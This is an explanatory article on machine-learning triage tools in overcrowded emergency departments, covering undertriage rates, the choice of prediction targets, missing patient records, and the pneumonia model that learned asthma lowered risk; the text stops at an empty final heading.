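# Using AI to triage patients in overcrowded hospitals, and the risk of misclassifying high-risk cases

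## How emergency departments sort patients and how often they get it wrong

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. In an emergency department, a nurse usually does this within minutes of a patient's arrival and assigns an acuity level, a grade of urgency that largely determines who sees a doctor first when beds and staff are short. US emergency departments received more than 143 million visits in 2018, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), and many are crowded enough for the order in which patients are seen to matter.

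Some hospitals now give triage nurses software that estimates a patient's risk and suggests a priority. Many of these tools use a model trained on the records of past visits. Each record pairs what staff knew when the patient arrived with what happened afterwards, and a program adjusts the weight of each piece of information until the model's predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The model then applies the same weights to new patients, on the assumption that they will resemble the old ones. *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, a project page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes one such effort at the health system Kaiser Permanente Northern California that draws on more than six million visits.

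A triage tool may speed care, but it may also label a seriously ill patient low-risk, meaning that the patient can safely wait. Nurses make that mistake too, and a hospital has to judge any tool against their record.

### From the door to an acuity level

Most US departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which ranks patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, developed it in 1998, and the Emergency Nurses Association has owned it since 2019. The nurse works through four questions in a fixed order. For example, in one of the association's teaching cases, a 57-year-old comes in after several days of coughing and reports a temperature of 38.3°C the night before.

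The nurse first decides whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as a breathing tube, a shock to restart the heart or emergency drugs. If so, the nurse assigns level 1, and treatment starts before anyone takes a full set of vital signs. A patient who is coughing but breathing adequately and answering questions does not qualify for level 1.

Next, the nurse decides whether the patient is at high risk. Level 2 is for patients who could easily deteriorate, who are newly confused or lethargic, or who are in severe pain or distress. Examples include chest pain that suggests a heart problem, signs of a stroke, a fever during chemotherapy and active suicidal intent. This step depends heavily on the nurse's judgement. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research that found nurses were about 43% accurate at this step.

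For patients who seem stable, the third question is how many kinds of resource they will use before a doctor can decide to admit, discharge or transfer them. Three blood tests count as one resource, but a blood test and an X-ray count as two. Intravenous fluids count as a resource, but tablets and a physical examination don't. Two or more resources means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. A healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat who needs a throat culture is level 4. An adult without symptoms who wants a new prescription for a lost inhaler is level 5. The coughing patient will probably need blood tests and a chest X-ray, so is provisionally level 3.

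The last question can change that. For adults, the scale flags a heart rate above 100 beats a minute, a breathing rate above 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92%. The coughing patient is breathing 26 times a minute with a saturation of 90%, so the nurse should raise the level to 2. These limits are reasons to reconsider the level rather than fixed rules, because a beta blocker can slow the pulse of a very sick person and a patient with chronic lung disease may normally have a saturation of 90%. In *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale*, a small study of 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness, triage took only one to five minutes.

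The level affects where and how soon a patient is treated. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues explain in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026) that high-acuity patients are evaluated immediately, while low-acuity patients are commonly sent to a fast track, where staff treat them quickly and often without a bed. Patients in the middle follow the ordinary route and tend to wait longer. The coughing patient would have been in this middle group if nobody had counted their breaths.

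Scales used in other countries, including the Manchester Triage System and the Australasian and Canadian scales, tie each grade to a time within which a clinician should see the patient. ESI sets no such times. An ESI level 2 is a judgement about risk, and how long the patient waits depends on the department that day.

### Why departments fill up

The coughing patient may wait first for a doctor and then, if the doctor decides to admit them, for a bed on a ward. The second wait contributes most to crowding. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *The State of Emergency Medicine in England* (2026) names "exit block" as the main cause of long waits. Exit block occurs when patients who need a ward bed cannot leave the emergency department because the wards are full. In 2025, an average of 93.1% of general and acute beds in England were occupied, and on an average day 12,906 people remained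 in hospital although they were medically fit to leave. When wards are full, emergency staff treat patients in corridors, new arrivals wait in chairs, and ambulance crews queue outside to hand over their patients.

Long waits also seem to prolong the bed shortage that causes them, because patients who wait longer then occupy beds for longer. *The impact of delays to admission from the emergency department* (Huang, Thind and colleagues, 2010) examined 13,460 visits to a Canadian teaching hospital and found that patients with an admission delay of more than 12 hours then stayed in hospital 12.4% longer than other patients, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

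Crowding can also distort triage. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that colleagues sometimes press the triage nurse to downgrade a patient because there is nowhere to put them, which it calls dangerous but not uncommon. Nurses have also tended to base the triage level on how many beds are free, although having to wait does not change a patient's level. The association removed two questions from the high-risk step in the fifth version of ESI, released in 2023, partly to stop nurses from doing this.

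In the best-known current estimate, the Royal College put the deaths involved at 15,860 in England in 2025, compared with 16,644 in 2024 and 1,657 in 2015. According to the notes to its press release, *How many deaths will it take before we see a meaningful plan* (2026), the college took the number of patients who spent 12 hours or more in major emergency departments during the year while waiting for admission, 1,141,944, and divided it by 72. The divisor comes from a study by Jones and colleagues in the *Emergency Medicine Journal*. The Independent reported that the study covered more than five million National Health Service patients and found one additional death for every 72 who spent eight to 12 hours in the department before getting a bed. The risk began to rise after five hours and grew with the wait.

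The college calls its figure conservative, and in one respect it probably is. The college takes a ratio from waits of eight to 12 hours and applies it to people who waited longer, and it leaves out everyone who waited less than 12 hours.

Patients aren't assigned to long waits at random, so if frailer patients wait longer, their frailty accounts for some of the extra deaths. In *Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients*, which covers 6,170 elderly patients, those who spent more than four hours in the emergency department had more other illnesses and lower scores on a mental test. After the researchers adjusted for these and several other differences, deaths within 30 days were still 44% higher in the delayed group. That makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to frailty, although the researchers could adjust only for what was recorded. The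 studies in the systematic review *Association between boarding in the emergency department and in-hospital mortality* have the same limitation, since all 12 were observational and only one was prospective. The college's figure of 15,860 is therefore a reasonable estimate of deaths that accompany long waits, but its calculation doesn't show that these deaths were avoidable, as the college claims.

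The calculation covers people who had already been triaged and were waiting for admission to a ward, so it does not estimate what better triage could save either. A triage tool can change the order in which patients are seen, and perhaps how quickly some leave, but it cannot add ward beds.

### Counting the errors

Undertriage means giving a patient a lower priority than their condition requires, and overtriage means giving a higher one. The table shows both for 100 hypothetical patients, six of whom are truly high-risk.

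| | Truly high-risk | Not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse gives level 1 or 2 | 4 | 16 (overtriage) | 20 |
| Nurse gives level 3, 4 or 5 | 2 (undertriage) | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The nurse undertriages 2 of the 100 patients but identifies only 4 of the 6 who are truly high-risk. That second measure, called sensitivity, is 67%, so a third of the sickest patients are in the wrong queue. The undertriage rate is much lower than a third because it is a share of all patients, most of whom were not in danger. A tool that called all 100 patients low-risk would be right 94 times and have a sensitivity of zero.

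Developers of triage tools often report a different number, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 6 sick patients and 94 others in the table form 6 × 94 = 564 such pairs. The nurse ranks the sick patient higher in 4 × 78 = 312 of them and lower in 2 × 16 = 32. The other 220 are ties, which count as half. The AUC is therefore (312 + 110) / 564, or about 0.75. A model that gives each patient a percentage risk produces far fewer ties and can score higher for that reason alone. The AUC also doesn't measure how many sick patients fall below the hospital's cutoff.

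### How often nurses get it wrong

The largest count of triage errors comes from *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), which examined 5,315,176 adult visits to the 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente Northern California between 2016 and 2020. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses graded treatments by how critical they were, and a program compared the care each patient later received with the level the triage nurse had assigned. For instance, a level 3 patient who later needed a ventilator counted as undertriaged, and a level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two resources counted as overtriaged. Clinicians who reviewed 200 records without seeing the program's classifications agreed with them in 96% of cases.

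By this measure, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%. Sensitivity was 65.9%, meaning that about a third of the patients who went on to need a critical intervention had started at level 3 or below. They included stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs but had been given level 4, and patients in septic shock at level 3. Nurses placed 61.4% of all visits at level 3, making it by far the largest group in which a sick patient could be overlooked. Undertriage rates varied threefold between hospitals and were higher for some groups of patients.

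Some of these errors could have been corrected with information the hospital already had. The drug that most often showed that a level 3 patient had been undertriaged was concentrated glucose, the emergency treatment for low blood sugar. More than half of the patients who received it were taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug. Sax and colleagues suggest flagging such prescriptions for the triage nurse, who has little time to search a record, and providing this kind of information is much of the case for a triage tool.

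The study's definitions are questionable in places, however, because they count some decisions that follow the triage rules as errors. Under the current handbook, an actively suicidal patient gets level 2 whatever tests follow, but if that patient uses fewer than two resources, the study's program records an overtriage. A similar problem affects the finding that nurses undertriaged 60.9% of patients who had a lifesaving intervention within an hour of arrival. The researchers' list of such interventions includes admission to the catheterization unit, where cardiologists open blocked arteries. The Emergency Nurses Association treats a stable patient's trip there as diagnostic, which would make level 2 correct, and nurses put most of the 60.9% at level 2. The definitions are less likely to explain the 14.1% whom nurses put at level 3 or lower, or the overall sensitivity of 65.9%, which counts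 either level 1 or level 2 as a success.

Other definitions yield very different rates. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* judged ESI levels by whether patients were admitted to critical care and found 1.3% undertriage and 65.5% overtriage. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Identify Subgroups of Misclassified Patients* (2024) reports undertriage of 0.8% and 0.2% at two Norwegian hospitals that use other triage scales, with almost no overtriage at either. Because the definitions differ, these rates don't show that Norwegian nurses are more accurate than Californian ones. For the same reason, a hospital can't tell whether a tool triages more accurately than its own staff by comparing a vendor's figure with a published undertriage rate. It has to score both on the same patients with the same definition. The published evidence is also dated, which is another reason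 to measure locally. The Kaiser departments were using version 4 of ESI, and Sax and colleagues caution that their results do not extend to version 5.

A newer paper from the group, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), covers the same hospitals and years but focuses on how undertriage affects patients. The study followed 5,929 people with one of three emergencies: bleeding around the brain, a tear in the aorta (the body's main artery) or a major heart attack. Nurses undertriaged 36.7% of them by the study's definitions, which again count as undertriaged some heart-attack patients who were at level 2 and reached the catheterization unit within an hour. Nurses assigned level 3 or lower to 20.8% of all the patients and to 39.2% of those with bleeding around the brain.

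The resulting delays varied by condition. For undertriaged patients with a brain bleed, doctors ordered a brain scan only 2.4 minutes later, which may not matter clinically, but they ordered blood-pressure drugs 33.3 minutes later. Undertriaged patients with a torn aorta waited 8.9 minutes longer for a scan order, 17.6 minutes longer for a drug order and about an hour longer to leave the department for definitive care. (The paper's abstract swaps the two drug delays; the figures here come from its results section.) Undertriaged heart-attack patients had almost no delay. All 21 departments had a protocol under which triage nurses arrange a rapid electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and the median time to order one was under five minutes whether or not the nurse had chosen the right triage level.

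## Choosing what the tool predicts and what it reads from the record

A model learns to predict urgency from the hospital records of past patients. These show which triage level the nurse chose, what the doctors did next and whether the patient got worse, but not how urgently the patient needed care. Developers therefore pick one of these recorded measures as a stand-in for urgency and train the model to predict it. This measure is called the target. Every target differs from urgency for some patients, and more data won't remove the difference.

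### What counts as the right answer

The triage level the nurse assigned is the most convenient target because almost every visit has one. *Predicting Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level, hospital admission, and admitting ward* (Agius, Cassar and colleagues, 2025) used it in a study of 653,546 visits to Mater Dei Hospital in Malta. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) has language models (systems trained on large amounts of text) compare patients two at a time, and it also takes the triage nurse's ESI level as the correct answer.

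A model trained to predict nurses' triage decisions learns their mistakes along with their skill. A model that reproduced every decision of the Kaiser Permanente nurses would score perfectly against them, yet miss the same third of critically ill patients. In practice, a model averages over many nurses, so it may avoid one nurse's isolated lapse, but it will repeat the errors that most nurses make.

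Hospital admission is a popular alternative target. It is common enough to supply plenty of examples, and it is decided by doctors rather than the triage nurse. But doctors' decisions depend partly on whether beds are free. If the wards are full, a doctor may send home a patient they would have admitted a week earlier, and the model then learns from that visit that similar patients are low-risk. *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* (Brown, Marostica and Martini, 2026) cites a study of more than 29 million visits in which hospitals' admission rates ranged from 14% to 72%. Some of that range must reflect how ill the patients were, but the paper also cites a study of pneumonia patients in which some doctors admitted twice as large a share as others in the same department.

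Brown and colleagues tested whether such habits affect prediction at the Mayo Clinic's emergency department in Phoenix. Among 44 clinicians who had each seen at least 1,000 patients, admission rates ranged from 24.3% to 39.9%. Yet when the researchers added the treating clinician to the model's inputs, its AUC rose only from 0.8906 to 0.8911. They conclude that differences between patients explain the spread, but the test is too weak to establish that. Most clinicians were within a few percentage points of the average, while patients' own chances of admission range from almost nothing to near certainty. Even if habit caused all the variation between clinicians, accounting for it would barely change how the model ranks patients. A study of one hospital also can't detect a habit that all its clinicians share.

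Intensive care, emergency surgery and death are closer than hospital admission to what triage is meant to catch, but they are rare. *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* covers 135,470 US visits, of which 16.2% ended in hospitalization and only 2.1% in a critical care outcome. At those rates, a department with 50,000 visits a year would have about 8,100 admissions for a model to learn from but only 1,050 critical cases, spread across many diseases.

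*Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with 229,245 emergency visits to a Chinese hospital and ended with 1,842 patients, of whom 214 had a critical event within 72 hours of triage. The researchers counted admission to intensive care, a breathing tube or ventilator, resuscitation, death, and certain other emergency treatments as critical events. They tried five types of algorithm, and four of them, including a simple weighted sum of the inputs, had AUCs of 0.82 or 0.83. The model they examined in most detail identified, at its cut-off, 42 of the 64 patients in a held-back group who had an event. The study included only patients who went on to observation or hospital care, so it provides little evidence about patients whom doctors sent home, and a triage nurse can't know in advance which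 patients will stay.

Treatment also alters these outcomes. A patient who gets antibiotics early may never need intensive care, so their record resembles that of someone who was never in danger. This error is called treatment confounding. Intensive care units also have limited beds, which *A decade of triage with the Manchester Triage System* acknowledges as a possible source of bias. Some emergencies end without any of these outcomes. Someone with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline within minutes but may go home the same day. Wu and colleagues added urgent treatments to the target, which captures some of these patients but also makes the target depend more on doctors' decisions.

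The target also affects how accurate a tool appears. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review of 14 studies, found AUCs from 0.642 to 0.991 but didn't pool them because the studies differed too much in what they predicted and how they tested it. A tool with a reported AUC of 0.90 for predicting admission isn't necessarily better for triage than one with a reported AUC of 0.85 for predicting death or intensive care.

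### How TriageGO arrives at a level

TriageGO predicts both admission and the rarer critical outcomes. Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed it under the names HopScore and E-triage, with a federal grant described in AHRQ's *HopScore*. They formed a company around it, which the diagnostics firm Beckman Coulter bought, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022). Most public information about TriageGO comes from the vendor or the developers, several of whom now work for Danaher, Beckman Coulter's parent company.

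Suppose a 72-year-old woman arrives by ambulance feeling weak. The nurse records a heart rate of 96, a breathing rate of 20, an oxygen saturation of 94%, a temperature of 37.1°C and a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) of 104. None of these crosses the ESI limits for considering level 2. She will probably need blood tests and an electrocardiogram, so the nurse would assign her level 3. Her record lists heart failure and chronic kidney disease.

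The tool reads her age, sex, mode of arrival, chief complaint (her main reason for coming), five vital signs and active medical problems. The nurse enters only the usual triage information. A diagram in the vendor's white paper, *TriageGO System Helps Johns Hopkins ED*, shows each vital sign graded as low, marginally low, normal, marginally high or high. Grading makes the inputs easier to explain but can discard useful detail. For that reason, *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models for triage patients*, which studied different models, kept the exact readings.

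The model then estimates three probabilities. Levin and colleagues define them as follows:

- critical care, meaning death in hospital or admission to intensive care
- emergency surgery, meaning any operation in a dedicated operating room within 12 hours of the decision to admit, discharge or transfer the patient
- admission to the hospital

The version described in *Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage More Accurately Differentiates Patients With Respect to Clinical Outcomes* (2018) produces these estimates with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each sort patients through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each tree learns from a different random sample of past visits, and the forest averages their predictions. It might give the woman a 7% risk of critical care, a 1% risk of emergency surgery and a 60% chance of admission.

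Next, the tool converts the probabilities into a level. It checks the critical care and surgery risks first and recommends level 1 or 2 if either is high enough. The vendor's white paper omits the actual cut-offs as proprietary, so this example uses 20% for level 1 and 5% for level 2. The woman's 7% risk of critical care puts her at level 2, one level more urgent than the ESI questions did. If both risks had been below 5%, the tool would have used her chance of admission to choose among the lower levels, for example level 3 at 25% or more, level 4 from 5% to 25% and level 5 below that.

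The boundary between the ordinary queue and the fast track depends on predicted admission, which can also reflect the hospital's bed supply and its doctors' habits. The critical care target has a different weakness, because its definition sets no time limit on a death in hospital. A patient who dies three weeks later counts the same as one who dies within the hour, although only the second may have needed a doctor immediately.

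The nurse sees the recommended level within seconds, with a short explanation in plain language. TriageGO builds the explanation from SHAP values (Shapley additive explanations), which divide a prediction among the inputs. The calculation starts from the average patient's risk and works out how much each input raises or lowers it, averaged over the different orders in which the inputs could be added. If the average risk of critical care is 2%, the woman's 7% might break down like this:

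2% (average) + 2.5 (heart failure) + 1.5 (kidney disease) + 0.5 (age) + 0.5 (blood pressure) = 7%

The nurse would then read that heart failure and kidney disease were the main reasons for level 2. These reasons explain how the model reached its estimate, but they don't show that the estimate is right. The nurse still assigns the level and can reject the recommendation, giving a reason that the developers use to refine the tool. Being able to reject it matters because the tool has no information about how the patient looks. Sophia Henry, a triage coordinator at Johns Hopkins, explained in *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System* (2017) that a patient the computer rates a solid level 4 may look sicker to the nurse.

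The developers train a separate version for each hospital because the same input can mean different things in different places. In the same article, Scott Levin, who helped develop the tool, said that patients who arrive by ambulance at Howard County General Hospital are usually quite sick compared with its other patients, but many who arrive that way at Johns Hopkins Hospital are not. Hinson (2023), another developer, says the algorithms can also be adapted to a hospital's resources and operational objectives. That may improve patient flow, but a shortage of beds doesn't make a patient's condition less urgent, so a hospital should ask exactly what the vendor has adapted.

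The strongest argument for this approach is that ESI level 3 contains patients with very different risks. The 2018 study applied the tool to 172,726 past visits, keeping the number of patients at each level the same as under ESI. The tool would have moved 14,326 level 3 patients up. Of these, 6.2% needed critical care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7% of all level 3 patients. Hospital admission was also more common, at 45.4% compared with 18.9%. The tool was applied only to past visits, so these results don't show that anyone would have received better care.

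The tool also moves some patients to a less urgent level. Levin gave the example of a young person with a headache who would wait for a bed at level 3 under ESI but might go to the fast track at level 4 with the tool. That is probably better for most such patients. But many of the Kaiser patients with bleeding around the brain had also started at level 3 or a less urgent level, and a headache with normal vital signs could be one of those cases. The clue may be that the pain began suddenly, but a tool can't use that detail if it receives only the word "headache".

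### What a patient's history adds

Unlike a busy triage nurse, a program can search old records in seconds. The clearest measurement of what this adds comes from *Predicting hospital admission at emergency department triage using machine learning* (Hong, Haimovich and Taylor, 2018), which used 560,486 visits to three emergency departments in Yale's hospital system between 2014 and 2017. The researchers trained one set of models on triage information, such as vital signs, the complaint and the nurse's ESI level. A second set used only history, including past diagnoses, medicines, earlier test results and previous visits, and a third used both. All the models also had the patient's age and other demographic details.

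The table gives the results for the best-performing type of model. The researchers set each cut-off so that the model correctly classified 85% of the patients who went home.

| Information used | AUC | Admitted patients identified |
|---|---|---|
| Triage only | 0.87 | 69% |
| History only | 0.87 | 73% |
| Both | 0.92 | 83% |

With both kinds of information, the model identified 14 more of every 100 admitted patients than it did with triage information alone, without raising more false alarms. The full version used 972 variables, but a much smaller version still reached an AUC of 0.91 using the ESI level, medicines, demographics and past use of the hospital. These figures may slightly overstate the model's performance because Hong and colleagues split the data by visit. Patients averaged 2.76 visits each, so some people in the test set also appeared in the training set.

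The result for history alone also raises a question about using admission as the target, because it shows that much of what an admission model detects is long-term poor health. A patient's old diagnoses and prescriptions predicted admission about as well as the vital signs, the complaint and the nurse's assessment did, even though they were the same the day before the visit, when there was no emergency. Long-term poor health is relevant to urgency, since a frail person can deteriorate quickly, but it doesn't measure how ill the person is today.

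Newer studies agree that patient history improves predictions, but differ on how much. In 2025, *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models for triage patients* examined 189,716 emergency patients and found that adding demographics, medical history and chief complaints predicted intensive care better than vital signs or the ESI level alone. It added all three together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of history. Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, found that past diagnoses, age and ESI level were the strongest single predictors of admission at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. At the Mayo Clinic, Brown and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.89 with a model that included only nine yes-or-no items of history, and its most important inputs included breathing rate, ESI level and temperature.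 A hospital with patchy records may lose little accuracy by starting with a short list of serious conditions.

### When the record is empty

A model can only use the history that the hospital holds. A visitor from another city, a recent immigrant or someone who normally goes to a competing hospital may be seriously ill and have no record there. Beckman Coulter's *TriageGO* page says the tool uses medical history "if available".

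The way developers turn a record into numbers can make a sick patient who is new to the hospital look healthy. In the Yale study, each category of disease was coded 1 if the patient's record contained a matching diagnosis and 0 if it didn't. A 0 could therefore mean that the patient didn't have heart failure or that nobody at Yale had asked about it. Counts of medicines and previous admissions have the same ambiguity. For two of the three algorithms, Hong and colleagues also replaced missing measurements, such as earlier blood tests, with the median for all patients. The new patient then appears to have no diseases, no medicines, no recent admissions and ordinary blood results.

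The third algorithm leaves missing values unfilled. At each branch of a decision tree, it sends patients with a missing value in whichever direction best fitted the training data. If most people without recent blood tests in that data were well, the algorithm will send a sick new patient without tests down the same branch as them.

The table compares the woman with heart failure at her own hospital and at one she has never visited. The risks and cut-offs are again invented, and her physical condition is the same in both columns.

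| | Hospital with her record | Hospital without it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of critical care | 7% | 3% |
| Risk of emergency surgery | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of admission | 60% | 35% |
| Recommended level | 2 | 3 |

Published accuracy figures may not reflect this problem because researchers often remove incomplete records before they test a model. Wu and colleagues excluded 126 patients who lacked required triage information, and *Can LLMs Rank?* used only visits with every triage field filled in. Those exclusions mostly concern information that staff did not record on the day, but a past diagnosis that the hospital never knew about does not appear as missing data.

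A developer can add a variable that shows whether the hospital has any earlier record of the patient, so that the model can treat "no known heart failure" differently from "no known history". This won't recover a missing diagnosis, so the hospital should also ask for the tool's sensitivity among first-time patients, and the screen should warn the nurse when a recommendation is based on an empty record. The nurse can then ask about serious illnesses and medicines, and enter the answers before relying on the recommended triage level.

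### Why predicting admission is not judging urgency

Nover and colleagues ran one of the larger direct comparisons between a model and triage nurses. At the end of each triage in September and October 2024, nurses at six Mount Sinai emergency departments predicted, yes or no, whether the hospital would admit the patient. The final data covered 46,912 visits and 574 nurses. The researchers had trained a model on visits from 2019 to 2023, using vital signs, demographics, past diagnoses and visits, the ESI level and the text of the triage notes. They compared its predictions with the nurses' predictions for the same patients.

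| | Nurses | Model, with a 30% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Sensitivity for admission | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| Share of predicted admissions that were correct | 52.2% | 60.6% |

Accuracy is the least informative of these measures, since the published figures imply that predicting "not admitted" for every patient would have been right about 80% of the time. The difference in sensitivity is more useful, as the model identified six more of every 100 admitted patients than the nurses did, or roughly 550 more people over the two months. A larger share of the model's predicted admissions were also correct.

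Combining the model's prediction with the nurse's did not improve accuracy. With a cut-off of 50%, the model alone was 86.7% accurate, and a vote that included the nurse's answer was 86.2% accurate. The model already had the triage level the nurses chose and the notes they wrote, so this result doesn't show that their judgement is worthless to it. The vote was also crude, because it counted a nurse who was certain the same as one who was guessing. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nurses did worse than a scoring tool overall but better when they were confident. A fairer test would record the nurse's confidence and let the model learn how much weight to give it.

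The Mount Sinai team wanted the predictions for planning beds. If ward staff know at triage that a patient will probably need a bed, they can start preparing it hours earlier, which could shorten the wait for admission. A false alarm is harmful in bed planning because it may hold a bed for someone who goes home while another patient waits in a corridor. The researchers didn't test the model in live use, but *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the health system planned to.

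Predicting who will be admitted is different from deciding who should be seen first, where missing a sick patient does more harm than overrating a stable one. An elderly person with a broken hip will almost certainly need a bed but may be stable for the next hour. A patient with dangerously low blood sugar needs glucose at once and may then go home. A model trained to predict admission would tend to rank the first patient above the second.

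Admission rates at each ESI level show how loosely the two are connected.

| ESI level | Admitted at Yale, 2014–2017 | Admitted at Mount Sinai, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 55.0% | 38.6% |
| 3 | 29.1% | 16.0% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

At Mount Sinai, more than a third of the patients whom nurses considered most urgent were not admitted, although some of them may have died in the department. Level 3 patients were almost twice as likely to be admitted at Yale as at Mount Sinai. Some of that gap may come from differences in the patients or in how nurses used the scale, and some from how admission was defined. Mount Sinai didn't count patients kept for observation in the emergency department as admitted, whereas the Mayo Clinic study included observation stays in its admissions. The same patient could therefore count as high-risk in one model's training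 data and low-risk in another's. A hospital that already has an accurate admission model for planning beds would need to test it again, against outcomes that reflect urgent need, before using it to decide who can wait.

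## Checking what the model has learned: the pneumonia model that rated asthma as low risk

Death is a less ambiguous target than hospital admission, but a model that predicts it accurately can still be wrong about who can safely go home. In the best-known example, from a mid-1990s research project, a program that searched pneumonia patients' records for patterns produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. The researchers noticed the contradiction before anyone used a model on patients, and none of their accounts mentions harm to a patient.

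### A rule that contradicted the doctors

The project, called Cost-Effective HealthCare, involved doctors and computer scientists at several institutions, including the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. They wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, where care is cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods of predicting which patients would die. The data covered 14,199 adults, all of them inpatients at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988.

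One of the eight methods was a rule learner, which looks for rules of the form "if a patient has these findings, the risk is high". *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example that a systolic blood pressure below 60 means high risk. A doctor can read such a rule and disagree with it. Another method was a neural network, which combined the findings through about 600 numerical weights. No weight corresponds to a medical statement, so a doctor who reads them learns almost nothing about why a patient scored low.

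Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural network as a graduate student, described the rule learner's results with Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The rule learner found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk of death below that of other patients.

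The neural networks were the most accurate models and a strong candidate for a clinical trial, but the team decided not to test them on patients. The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern, but they were more worried about similar patterns that no rule had revealed. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk, and nobody would have known. The team went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each finding. The logistic regression had the same asthma pattern, but the team could correct it by changing one number. In the same period, *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) presented a readable rule that sorts patients into five classes.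 The rule was derived from 14,199 inpatients, apparently the same ones whose data the team had used.

Part of this history is based on recollection. Ambrosino and colleagues list asthma among their inputs but do not print the asthma rule. Because the neural network had learned from the same data, Caruana inferred that it shared the pattern. The pattern is not in doubt, because it appeared again in the 2015 analysis of the original records.

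Choosing logistic regression as the safer model may also have sacrificed less accuracy than the story suggests. On the 14,199 inpatients, the neural network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher. Caruana and colleagues report a much wider gap, 0.86 against 0.77, on a second set of patients. But Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, show that logistic regression had reached 0.83 on that second set with half the training data and did worse with all of it, possibly because of how it selected its variables. A rule-based model scored 0.851 on the same patients, and the neural network's 0.863 was not significantly better.

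### How good treatment hides a risk

The invented figures below show how treatment confounding (mistaking well-treated patients for low-risk ones) can reverse a comparison. In this example, patients with and without asthma were equally ill in every other respect when they arrived, whichever treatment they received.

| | Deaths among patients with asthma | Deaths among patients without asthma |
|---|---|---|
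| Intensive care | 45 of 900 (5%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| No intensive care | 20 of 100 (20%) | 108 of 900 (12%) |
| All patients | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) | 112 of 1,000 (11.2%) |

Patients with asthma die more often than other patients when both groups get intensive care, and also when neither does. They die less often overall because nine in ten of them get intensive care, compared with one in ten of the others. A model trained on the diagnosis and the outcome, but not the treatment, learns the overall death rates in the bottom row. If a hospital followed that model and kept all 1,000 patients with asthma out of intensive care, it should expect 200 of them to die instead of 65.

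Testing the model on patients it has not seen does not expose the error. Those patients come from the same hospitals, so the asthmatics among them also received intensive care and tended to survive. A model that rates them as low-risk will score better on such a test than one that doesn't. Caruana makes this his main argument against choosing a medical model by its accuracy alone in the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*.

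In 1997, Cooper and colleagues wrote that their predictions could guide the choice between home and hospital only if a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They could not test this assumption, because their data contained no patients treated at home and it would have been unethical to send seriously ill people home at random. The assumption can fail for patients with asthma, whose risk in hospital may be low because of the care they receive there.

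The second set of patients, from 1991 to 1994, included people treated at home, but the assumption still mattered. In their 2005 paper, Cooper and colleagues examined a cut-off at which the neural network would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients. Five of those 394 (1.3%) died, had a severe complication or needed intensive care for a failing heart, failing lungs or shock. Doctors treated 280 patients at home, and five of those (1.8%) had such an outcome. The network's rate was slightly lower, but at least 114 of its 394 patients had been in hospital, and some of them may have done well for that reason.

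Cooper and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and argue that it is more plausible when the predicted risk is about 1% and the model takes many characteristics into account. That argument is reasonable for a healthy young adult, whose risk is low wherever they are treated, but not for a group whose predicted risk is low because hospitals treat it aggressively. The same assumption underlies their estimate that following the model could save the United States $1.479 billion a year in 1994 dollars, though they call the analysis preliminary.

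### Was intensive care really the reason?

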